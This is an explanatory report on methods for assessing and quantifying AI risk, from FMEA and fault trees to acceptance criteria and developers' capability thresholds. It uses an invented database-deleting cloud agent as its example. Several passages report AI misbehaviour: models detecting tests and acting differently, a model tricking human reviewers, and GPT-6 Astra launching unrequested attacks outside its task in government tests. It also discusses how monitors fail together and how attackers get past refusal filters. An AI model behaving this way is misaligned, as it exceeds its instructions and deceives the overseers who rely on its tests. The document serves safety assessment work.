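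Gipiškis and colleagues warn that their catalogue isn't exhaustive. No catalogue can include a hazard that nobody has thought of, and a long one can seem complete when it isn't. Databases of past AI incidents can also mislead, because many rely on voluntary reports and so may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or most serious ones.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts of a system. For each part, analysts ask how it could fail, why, what would happen next and which safeguards are in place. One part of the retailer's system is the label that marks each database as test or live. The label could be wrong if an engineer turned a test database into the live one and forgot to change the label. The agent would then delete customers' orders even though it followed its instructions exactly.

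FMEA is better suited to the software around a model than to the model itself. As Wisakanto and colleagues explain, engineers can divide a power grid into generators and transformers and combine their failure rates, but they can't break down a neural network this way. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the component is a model's entire alignment mechanism, the training meant to make it behave as intended, and the failure is that the model learns to trick human reviewers. An analyst can record that failure but can't identify the part of the network where it would happen. FMEA can also miss accidents in which every part works, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander.

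*The Competence Shadow* (2026) warns that an FMEA table based on thorough human analysis can look identical to one that an AI system drafted and staff accepted without further analysis. An assessor should therefore ask whether people looked for failures themselves before they saw the AI's list.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is designed to find hazards that arise even when each part works as intended. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, that give commands and receive feedback. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a chain that leads from a loss to a hazard, then to an unsafe control action and finally to a constraint that would prevent it. For the retailer, the chain might be:

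- Loss: customers' orders disappear.
- Hazard: a deletion can reach live data before anyone has properly checked it.
- Unsafe control action: an engineer approves the deletion of a live database because the approval screen shows only its number and its label.
- Constraint: the screen must also show when customers last used the database.

STPA depends on the diagram, so if another team has an agent that can change labels and nobody draws it, the analysis will miss the errors that agent could cause. The method also takes a lot of work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* presents a tool that uses language models to help with the analysis, and applies STPA to the tool itself because an AI system that helps analyse safety can itself affect safety.

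A bow-tie diagram has one event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Safeguards go on the lines between them. If the event is the deletion of the live database, the causes include a wrong label, hidden instructions and a stolen password. The engineer's approval is a safeguard between these causes and the deletion. The consequences include lost orders and a closed shop, and a backup is a safeguard that could limit the damage.

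The diagram is easy to read, but analysts have to identify the event before drawing it, so the method is better at organising known dangers than at finding new ones. It can also make safeguards look more independent than they are. If the agent's password also gave access to the backups, a single error could delete both the database and its backups.

In red-teaming, people try to make a system behave harmfully. Campos and colleagues recommend an open-ended version in which testers inside and outside the company look for risks beyond the known types. The software firm could build a copy of the retailer's cloud account, mislabel some databases, leave a password in a file and watch what the agent does. This method is the most likely to surprise the analysts, because they observe the agent's actual behaviour.

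A red team that finds no hazards hasn't shown that the system is safe, because testers have limited time and can try only what occurs to them. Ziosi and colleagues add that tests may give a model fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will, so some hazards may appear only after release.

Using several methods helps because they miss different things. The retailer might find the wrong label through FMEA, the poor approval screen through STPA and the exposed password through red-teaming. Wisakanto and colleagues attribute some surprises to blind spots in the assessment. For example, the engineers may all know that the live database has the wrong label, but the risk manager may not have asked them. Other hazards may be impossible to foresee, and for those they recommend leaving ample margin in the estimate of risk.

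### A complete entry in the risk register

A risk register records the hazards that an organisation has found. Ziosi and colleagues want it to include the scope, the assumptions, the methods and any later changes. Touzet and colleagues add that a scenario should list events in causal order, from the hazard to the final harm, and show where safeguards might fail. The retailer's entry could look like this:

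| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | The database clean-up agent, with its current model version, in the retailer's main cloud account |
| Source | The agent can delete any database in the account and relies on labels to choose |
| Event | While removing old test databases, the agent deletes the live order database |
| Sequence | The live database has a "test" label; the agent selects it; an engineer approves the deletion without recognising its number |
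| Consequence | The shop closes until staff restore the database; up to a day's orders disappear; some customers have paid for goods that the retailer has no record of |
| Existing controls | The agent's instructions limit it to databases with a "test" label; an engineer approves each deletion; the system makes a backup every night in a separate account |
| Known weaknesses | The first two controls both rely on the label; staff have never tested a full restoration |
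| Assumptions | The agent can't reach the backup account; no other software changes the labels; the backups are complete |
| Owner | The retailer's head of cloud operations |
| Methods | FMEA and STPA |
| Review | After any change to the model, permissions or approval screen, or any attempt by the agent to act outside its task |

An entry labeled only "AI agent error" would be much less useful, because it wouldn't show which control should prevent the deletion. Staff can check each assumption in the more detailed entry. If they find that the agent can reach the backup account, they have to revise the entry at once, even if the agent has never deleted anything by mistake.

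Campos and colleagues define the risk owner as the person responsible for managing a particular risk. Here the owner should have the authority to withdraw the agent's access. The software firm controls the approval screen, so the owner also needs a contact there who can get it changed.

The stolen password needs its own entry because a control that works against a wrong label could be useless against it. An agent that used the password might bypass the engineer's approval. Neither entry is complete enough for a decision until someone estimates how likely each event is and how much harm it would do.

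## Estimating the risk before and after safeguards

The retailer's register entry describes how its agent could delete the live order database, but not how often this would happen or how much damage it would do. In 1981 the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick divided risk into three questions, which Touzet and colleagues still use: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? The last two have to be answered separately for each scenario, so the risk from the agent is a list of scenarios with their likelihoods and consequences.

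To find out what the safeguards achieve, an assessor has to answer the last two questions twice, once without the safeguards and once with them.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as the agent trying to delete a live database, and works forward. The tree forks at each safeguard, with one branch where the safeguard stops the deletion and another where it doesn't. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along a path to find how likely that outcome is.

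A fault tree starts with the harm and works backward to its causes, which the analyst joins with "or" if any one of them is enough and with "and" if all are necessary. For two independent causes A and B, the rules are:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

If the two aren't independent, the second rule becomes P(A) × P(B, given A).

Suppose the agent tries to delete a live database in 6 tasks per million because of a wrong label, and in 4 per million because it misreads its instructions. Both causes occur in the same task too rarely to matter, so the total is 10 per million, or 1 in 100,000.

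Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working in both directions, since each can reveal steps that the other misses. But a fault tree, like FMEA, can't break down the model itself. They compare this to analysing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

### A formula for misuse

Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified formula for a scenario in which someone misuses a model:

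P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

As an invented example, suppose there is an 80% chance that a model can plan an attack on a power grid, a 10% chance that someone will use it for this within a year if it can, and a 5% chance that such an attempt will cause a severe blackout. The risk of a severe blackout from such an attempt is then 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 1 in 250. If the developer could show that the model lacks the skill, the first factor would be close to zero, and so would the risk, regardless of what attackers wanted to do.

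The authors don't expect anyone to know such probabilities exactly. Assessors choose from broad bands, most of which span a factor of ten. Likelihood level 8 covers anything above 1 in 10, level 7 runs from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and so on down. There are six levels of severity, which also cover unemployment, environmental damage and other harms:

| Severity level | Deaths (at least) | Damage (at least) |
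|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion |

The $40 billion is probably a misprint for $400 billion, since levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 all equate one death with $10 million.

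A second table converts each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. If the blackout did $7 billion of damage, its severity of 3 and likelihood of 6 would give a risk level of 5. A summary report then shows the highest risk level that assessors found in each area. This keeps milder scenarios from averaging out a serious one, but an area with ten scenarios at level 5 gets the same result as an area with only one.

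### The cloud agent in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software firm's agent performs 1,000,000 tasks a year across all its customers. It tries to delete live data in 1 of every 100,000 tasks. If nobody intervened, half of these attempts would succeed, and the other half would fail because the agent lacks the necessary permission. Each successful deletion costs $2 million. The firm has two safeguards, an automatic monitor that stops 90% of the dangerous deletions and a human review that stops 80% of the rest.

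| Stage | Calculation | Deletions a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without monitor or review | 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/2 | 5 | $10 million |
| With the monitor | 5 × 0.1 | 0.5 | $1 million |
| With the monitor and review | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.1 | $200,000 |

The inherent risk is 5 deletions and $10 million a year, and the residual risk is 0.1 deletions and $200,000 a year. These figures treat the agent's limited permissions as part of the system. As with the saw, the inherent risk depends on the baseline. If the agent's permissions were not limited, all 10 attempts would succeed and the inherent risk would double to $20 million a year.

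An average of 0.1 deletions a year could mean one deletion every ten years. It could also mean ten deletions at once, about once a century, when a faulty new version of the model reaches every customer on the same day. The expected cost is the same, but the second pattern is more likely to bankrupt the firm. An assessor should therefore report both the average and how large a single bad event could be.

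Broad bands can hide an improvement of this size. Suppose each deletion cost $10 million, enough to reach severity level 1. The safeguards would reduce the chance of at least one deletion a year from almost certain (likelihood level 8) to just under 10% (level 7). In the table from Wisakanto and colleagues, both combinations give a risk level of 4, even though the safeguards prevent 49 of every 50 deletions. The bands are useful for ranking very different scenarios, but a firm needs finer estimates to judge whether a safeguard is worth having.

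### Safeguards that fail together

The figure of 0.1 assumes that the monitor and the reviewers fail independently, so that reviewers are as good at catching the deletions the monitor missed as at catching any others. This assumption is often untrue.

Consider 100 dangerous deletions. The monitor misses 10, and the reviewers, if they saw all 100, would miss 20. If the failures are independent, the reviewers miss 20% of the monitor's 10, so 2 deletions get past both. But the deletions that fool the monitor may be the ones that also fool people. If the reviewers miss 60% of them, 6 get through, and the yearly figure is

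5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.3 deletions, or $600,000.

The residual risk has tripled, although each safeguard on its own works as well as before. If the reviewers missed everything the monitor missed, the review would add no protection and the residual risk would be 0.5.

When one cause defeats several safeguards at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. For the retailer, the cause could be a live database mislabeled "test", since both the monitor and the reviewer may rely on the label. A monitor built on the same model as the agent might misunderstand an instruction in the same way. Reviewers might also pay less attention because they know the monitor has already approved the deletion.

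The firm can estimate the overlap by planting fake dangerous deletions, recording which ones the monitor misses, and mixing those into the reviewers' ordinary work. Testing each safeguard separately would give the 90% and 80% figures but not the 60%. Touzet and colleagues observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to leave out such dependencies. A reader who sees several failure rates multiplied together should ask whether each one was measured on the cases that the previous safeguard missed.

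### Why a benchmark score is not a risk estimate

A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks. Cybench, for example, contains 40 exercises in breaking codes and finding and exploiting flaws in software. During 2025, the best score by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models rose from about 20% of the tasks to more than half. The models had clearly become more skilled, but the scores don't show how many more companies criminals would break into.

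A benchmark score is evidence about the first factor in the misuse formula and perhaps part of the third, and an assessor has to estimate the rest separately. The risk could stay the same after a higher score if the attackers already had the skill. It could also rise without a higher score if an equally capable model became much cheaper.

Scores can also be too low, so Wisakanto and colleagues treat them as only a lower bound on what a model can do.

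A few developers use measures closer to the effect on attackers. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the AI company Magic defined its threshold for cyber risk as a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks. Someone would still have to estimate how many more attacks there would be at the lower cost.

### Asking experts to bridge the gap

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked security experts to translate Cybench results into a probability of harm. In the study's scenario, a criminal group gets into a large American company through targeted phishing emails, installs malware, and steals money or data or demands a ransom. The study covered only the step of developing working malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of succeeding at this step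 without an AI model at 25%.

The researchers chose five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human team between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each one, they asked the experts to assume it was the hardest task the criminals' model could solve, and to estimate the chance that the malware would succeed. The experts had 15 minutes per task to write down an estimate, discuss it in one of two groups, and revise it.

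The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the 2024 models then available, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. The second range may now be more relevant, given Mythos Preview's skill at finding and exploiting flaws.

The estimates come from very few people. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers removed the answers of two who had misunderstood what was asked. Some participants also felt drawn to give a higher estimate for each task than for the one before, because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

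The range was wide largely because the two groups disagreed. One argued that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve hard exercises would help them a lot. The other replied that the exercises are isolated puzzles, whereas writing real malware involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Testing models on more puzzles of the same kind wouldn't settle this, because the groups disagreed about what solving the puzzles proves. Murray and colleagues recommend studies that measure how much a model helps people with realistic tasks.

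### From one step to a whole attack

A later project extended the method to complete attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model has the same basic structure:

expected harm a year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × P(an attempt succeeds) × damage per success

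The researchers divided the probability that an attack succeeds into steps, such as getting into a network and gaining wider permissions. They estimated the probability of each step given that the attacker had completed the one before, which partly avoids the mistake in the monitor example of treating dependent events as independent. They used historical data and expert advice to set the figures for a world where AI gives attackers no useful help. They then estimated how each figure would change if attackers had a model with a given score on Cybench or on BountyBench, a test based on real software flaws.

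Nine human experts made the estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. Each expert had to supply 50 estimates, and the process took weeks or months. For the other scenarios, the researchers instructed an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security experts.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a model that could solve every task in the two benchmarks. AI sometimes increased the number of attackers and sometimes their success rate or the damage they did, and no single factor explained the increase in every scenario. A developer that tracked only the success of individual attacks could therefore miss a large part of the risk.

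The estimated harm fell in the remaining two scenarios, one of which was state espionage. The AI estimator's stated reason was that current tools might hinder very skilled attackers. But its ranges were also narrower than those in the no-AI baseline, and the researchers think this lowered the averages. The apparent fall may therefore be partly an artefact of the method.

The AI estimator and the human experts agreed closely about probabilities in the ransomware scenario, differing by less than 6% on average. But the AI's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the humans'. The humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the AI's. If the humans are right, the results for the other eight scenarios may be much too low.

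The project also shows why a best guess can be misleading. Experts who give a single number tend to give the most likely value, which is lower than the average when the worst case is far worse than the typical one. Murray and colleagues use a standard formula for quantities with no natural upper limit:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the software firm's engineers think 10 attempted deletions a year is most likely, but there could be as few as 1 or as many as 100. The weighted average is (1 + 4 × 10 + 100) / 6 = 23.5, so the expected cost without safeguards is $23.5 million rather than $10 million. To combine several uncertain quantities, the researchers use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each quantity and multiplies them. This produces a range of possible totals instead of one figure.

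The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which is sensible because human and AI estimates can differ tenfold. Comparisons within a model are more useful, for instance for finding the step of an attack where AI helps most and a new defence might do the most good.

### A biology trial

Uplift studies can replace some of the guesswork with experiments that compare how well people do a task with and without a model. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt biology tasks, some with the help of AI models from mid-2025. Success, the main outcome, did not differ significantly between the groups.

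This is better evidence about real help than a biology quiz for the model, because the people had to do the work themselves. But the result's confidence interval was wide. Suppose, as an invented example, that 4 people in each half of such a trial had succeeded. The best estimate would be that the model made no difference, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about a quarter of the success rate without the model to almost four times it. A fourfold increase would matter a great deal if many people were trying to make a weapon.

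The trial is therefore evidence against claims that mid-2025 models made novices much more capable, but it doesn't rule out that they gave some help. It also doesn't show how much newer models would help, or how much any model would help a trained biologist. To estimate the risk of a biological attack, an analyst would still need to know how many people would try, whether they could obtain the materials, and how much harm they could do.

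### The case against putting numbers on AI risk

AI has no accident record like the one that lets insurers predict car crashes. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) reports that even for ordinary cyberattacks, researchers and companies still mostly describe the likelihood in words. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found no public source with complete data on the number of AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies and the share that led to data breaches.

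Testing can fill part of this gap for accidents, but it takes many tests. If the software firm ran 100,000 realistic tasks and the agent never tried to delete live data, the true rate of attempts could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the firm would need about 300,000 tasks with no attempts. Testing is much less informative about catastrophes because nobody can stage them.

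Unlike a faulty valve, an attacker can also adapt. If a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, chance of getting through at least once. The real figure could be lower if the developer closes the account after a few attempts, or higher if the attacker learns from each refusal. The filter's success rate on a fixed list of requests is therefore a poor guide to how well it will stop a determined person.

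Another worry is false precision, because a figure such as 0.004 looks measured even when each factor is a guess. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may produce only a very broad range. A manager who sees only the middle of that range will be too confident.

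The most difficult problem is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Wisakanto and colleagues report that red teams increasingly struggle with models that can detect tests and adapt to them. If the cloud agent avoided live databases only when it recognised a test environment, 300,000 clean results would be little evidence of how it behaves in real use. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate look more certain without making it more accurate.

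Despite these objections, decision-makers can't avoid assuming a probability by refusing to state one. Suppose the software firm already has its monitor and is deciding whether to pay $600,000 a year for human review. If the reviewers' failures are independent of the monitor's, the review prevents 0.4 deletions a year and saves $800,000. If the reviewers miss 60% of what the monitor missed, it prevents only 0.2 and saves $400,000. On cost alone, the firm should pay for the review in the first case but not in the second. If the firm rejects the review because the risk is "low", it is still making an assumption about these numbers, but one that nobody can check.

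A capability threshold can also contain a hidden judgement about how much risk is tolerable, as Raman and colleagues point out. A developer that releases every model scoring below 50% on a hacking test has assumed that the risk at 49% is low enough, even if it has never estimated that risk.

This reply shows that people should state their assumptions, but it doesn't show that the resulting numbers are accurate. Numbers are most useful for comparing safeguards in the same system and for finding where experts disagree, as the two groups did in the malware study. They are least reliable as estimates of the total probability of catastrophe. For the cloud agent, an honest estimate would be a range of 0 to 0.5 deletions a year with both safeguards, depending on how their failures overlap, with a note that the range assumes the agent behaves at work as it does in tests.

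### When the safeguard is inside the model

The firm can measure its agent's inherent risk by switching off the monitor and the review in a copy of the system. But a developer can't simply switch off the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, because that training changed the same weights that hold the model's skills.

For misuse, a developer can reasonably approximate the released model without its safeguard by testing a version from before the refusal training, or a copy fine-tuned until it stops refusing. Neither is an exact match, since the earlier version may lack later improvements and the fine-tuning may damage some skills. But attackers who defeat the refusals would have a similar model, so the test measures a danger that could actually occur.

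The malware study suggests how to put the two estimates together. Murray and colleagues separated the chance that an attacker succeeds with access to the model's abilities from the chance of getting that access. Their experts estimated only the first, and refusal training affects the second. Suppose the malware succeeds 35% of the time with the model's help and 25% without it, and that refusals and other safeguards leave only one criminal group in five with access. The overall success rate is then

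0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 25% = 27%.

The risk is 35% before safeguards (inherent risk) and 27% after them (residual risk). Compared with a world without the model, the marginal increase is 10 percentage points in inherent risk and 2 points in residual risk. If the developer publishes the weights and anyone can easily remove the refusals, almost every group has access and the residual risk rises back to nearly 35%.

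For the nine cyberattack scenarios, Murray and colleagues estimate only the inherent risk, because they assume that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous abilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes combining evidence about threats with evidence about how well a developer's safeguards work, which would allow an estimate of the residual risk too.

Accidents are harder to separate in this way. The cloud agent avoids live databases partly because it learned in training to follow instructions, and the same training makes it useful for cleaning up databases. A version without that training might not be able to do the job at all, so the retailer would learn nothing from its rate of accidental deletions. For accidents, the practical baseline is the trained model as the developer supplies it, without the monitor, the review or any other safeguard that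 someone could remove while the agent still worked. An assessor who uses this baseline has to repeat the estimate whenever the developer retrains the model, because retraining can change the inherent risk even if every external safeguard stays the same.

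## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

The software firm expects its cloud agent to delete between 0 and 0.5 live databases a year, depending on how often its safeguards fail together. To judge that risk, the firm needs a risk criterion, a rule set in advance for how much risk is acceptable. Suppose it accepts at most one deletion every five years, or 0.2 a year. If the monitor and the reviewers fail independently, the estimate is 0.1 and the firm can go ahead. If the reviewers miss 60% of what the monitor missed, the estimate is 0.3 and the firm has to add safeguards or withdraw the agent.

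The firm can also use the criterion to decide what to measure. The monitor lets through 0.5 deletions a year, so the reviewers can miss at most 40% of those (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). A measured miss rate of 38% would meet the criterion but leave almost no margin for error.

The firm should set its limit before it sees the risk estimate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk is acceptable. A manager who already knew the estimate was 0.3 deletions a year might decide that one every three years is tolerable. However, a fixed limit gives the firm a reason to produce a low estimate, so someone with no stake in the launch should check the estimate's assumptions.

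### Fixed limits

The best-known numerical limits on risk come from aviation and nuclear power. They are easy to misquote because each applies to a particular event and is expressed in a particular unit.

| Field | Number | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| American aviation | 1 in a billion per flight hour | Each failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing |
| British nuclear power | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | The risk of death to a member of the public |
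| American nuclear power | 0.1% of certain other risks | The risk of death from reactor accidents |
| American reactor design | Less than once in 10,000 years | Damage to the reactor core |

American aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1B* defines this as a chance of one in a billion or less per flight hour, averaged over the flight. A failure with a 1 in 200 million chance of happening during a five-hour flight would therefore just meet the limit. Sassofia (2024), a training company, gives the European version as "of the order of" one in a billion or less, so the limit isn't exact.

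Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit applies to each failure condition that could cause a fatal accident, not to the overall chance of a crash. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that aircraft systems had been causing about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and that the target became fewer than one. On the assumption that a large aircraft has about 100 such conditions, each is allowed a hundredth of the total, or one accident per billion flight hours. An AI developer that used this number for a single hazard would have to know how many other hazards share the total, and nobody has a complete list for a general-purpose model. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a similar "risk budget" for AI that limits how much risk each component of a system may contribute, but someone still has to choose the total.

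Koessler and colleagues give the British figures per plant-year, but the figures make more sense as one person's annual risk of death, since the British guidelines concern risk to individuals. If 1,000 neighbours each faced a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, a plant would kill about one person a decade, whereas an annual limit of 1 in 10,000 for the whole plant would allow one death in 10,000 years.

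Even a level of risk called "unacceptable" may sometimes be allowed. Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles*, a consultancy's account of an earlier edition of the British rules, describes the upper levels as targets that a plant may exceed if its operator makes an extremely robust case. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), is also mostly guidance. But operators can't simply ignore it, because nobody can operate a nuclear plant without a licence from ONR.

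The regulator also allows less harm from more frequent faults. For someone outside the site, ONR sets an upper target of 1 millisievert of radiation for a fault expected more than once in 1,000 years, and 10 millisieverts for one expected between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years. The software firm could similarly tolerate an average of 0.2 deletions a year but only a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fault that hits ten customers at once. A faulty model version that did this once a century would average only 0.1 deletions a year, within the first limit, but its yearly chance of about 1 in 100 would exceed the second.

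Wasil, Clymer and colleagues explain in *Affirmative safety* (2024) that the 0.1% in the American figures is a share of the other risks Americans face, not a probability. If other accidents killed 5 in every 10,000 people each year, the goal for reactor accidents would be 5 in 10 million. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulator uses its safety goals mainly to judge whether plants need new requirements.

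Wasil and colleagues suggest illustrative limits for AI, including 1 in 100,000 for a major biological threat or a widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They don't state a period, and the total risk allowed would depend greatly on what each limit covers. If ten developers each released five models a year for a decade, a limit of 1 in 100,000 per release would allow a total risk of about 1 in 200. The same limit for the whole industry over that decade would be 500 times stricter.

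### As low as reasonably practicable

Between the two British levels, risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator has to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Koessler and colleagues trace this framework to Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 and report that the nuclear, aerospace and maritime industries have since adopted it in several countries.

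ALARP is stricter than Learned Hand's formula for negligence. Suppose the software firm has met its limit with 0.1 deletions a year, costing $200,000 a year. A one-hour delay before each deletion takes effect would halve both the deletions and their cost, but would cost customers $150,000 a year in wasted time. Hand's formula wouldn't require the delay, because it costs more than the $100,000 it saves. ALARP probably would, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit isn't grossly disproportionate. If the delay cost $5 million a year, the firm could reasonably refuse.

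Nobody has defined how large a disproportion must be to count as gross, so critics call the principle vague. Some also think it makes people too cautious and holds back innovation. Its advantage over a simple limit is that a firm must keep looking for improvements after it reaches 0.2. For a general-purpose model, the drawbacks of a safeguard include all the legitimate uses it blocks, which are much harder to value than an hour's delay.

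### At least as good as the existing system

European transport regulators have a rule called GAMAB, from the French initials for "globally at least as good". It requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing one. Regulators then don't have to agree on an acceptable number of deaths, but they do need a comparable system that people already accept.

The retailer might compare the cloud agent with the engineers who used to clean up its databases. If engineers across all the firm's customers deleted a live database once every four years, or 0.25 a year, the agent would pass at 0.1 deletions a year and fail at 0.3. The comparison is fair only if the amount of work is the same. An agent that is safer per task but does ten times as many tasks could still cause more deletions than the engineers did.

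Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject average human performance as a standard for safety-critical AI because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do. The example partly supports their argument, since a faulty model version can affect every customer, while an engineer's mistake affects only one.

### Why AI developers use capability thresholds

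At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. They could base this threshold on estimates of risk or on model capabilities, and most have used capabilities. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer commits to stated safeguards or to stopping.

The main reason is that a developer can test whether a model finds software flaws, but can't measure how many people will use that skill to attack hospitals. Koessler and colleagues consider risk limits better in principle but still too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. They recommend that companies set a risk limit, work out which capabilities would push risk above it, and base their decisions mainly on whether a model has those capabilities.

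The malware estimates from the previous section show how this could work. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make one attempt a year, a success causes $1 million in damage, and a quarter of attempts succeed without AI. The expected damage is $25 million a year. If a developer tolerates an extra $5 million, the overall success rate can rise by 5 percentage points, to 30%. Without safeguards, the threshold is the level of model skill at which experts expect a 30% success rate. If safeguards leave only one group in five with access, a model could raise those groups' success rate to 50% before total damage reached the limit (0.2 × 25 points = 5 points).

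Someone who checked this threshold could challenge the number of criminals or the strength of the safeguards. If a developer sets a threshold without such a calculation, others can challenge only the developer's intuition. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability might cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely this was. That can make a threshold too lax, or too strict if attackers have no access or their targets are well defended.

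Separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology may allow very different amounts of risk without anyone noticing. Limits expressed in deaths or dollars would reveal the difference. Capability thresholds also miss harms that need no unusual skill, such as discrimination.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks of 12 companies. None stated the highest probability of a harm of a given severity that the company would accept. OpenAI came closer than most, because it counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's figures for misuse were more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But these figures define only severity, and a company still has to decide whether, for example, a 1 in 100 chance of such harm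 is too high.

The overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. They are based on a standard from the same research organisation, SaferAI, and measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. The absence of any stated probability is more telling because it doesn't depend on how the researchers weighted their criteria.

### OpenAI's Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the Critical level could open up new routes. For hacking, High includes automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Critical includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release.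 If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified safeguards that would be adequate for that level.

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for hacking, which its system card described as a precaution. In August 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, and later paused some training. Acting before the tests were conclusive was sensible, because waiting for certainty could have meant working with a Critical model under weaker controls.

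On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for hacking. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking capabilities. The release began two days later with a limited set of organisations, and OpenAI promised in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that paying ChatGPT users would get access within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI also plans to offer wider access with less restrictive safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

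The Critical designation therefore changed who could use which abilities but did not keep the model off the market. This is defensible if the restrictions work, since a programmer who wants help with a spreadsheet doesn't need a tool for attacking power grids. The public's risk now depends on how often the refusals fail, how many attackers try to get around them, and whether the testers keep their access secure. The Critical threshold measures the hazard but none of these factors, so readers can infer very little about the residual risk from Astra's designation.

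The threshold also concerns what a model can do when asked, not what it does unasked. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results don't show how often the released product would do this, because the filters were off and the targets weren't real. But they are a good reason to add a second criterion for how often a model exceeds its instructions, like the software firm's limit for its agent.

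### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies

Anthropic has changed its rule for stopping several times. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception, so that it might reduce its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case it would also press for American regulation.

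Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went further. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published risk reports and on roadmaps for future safety work.

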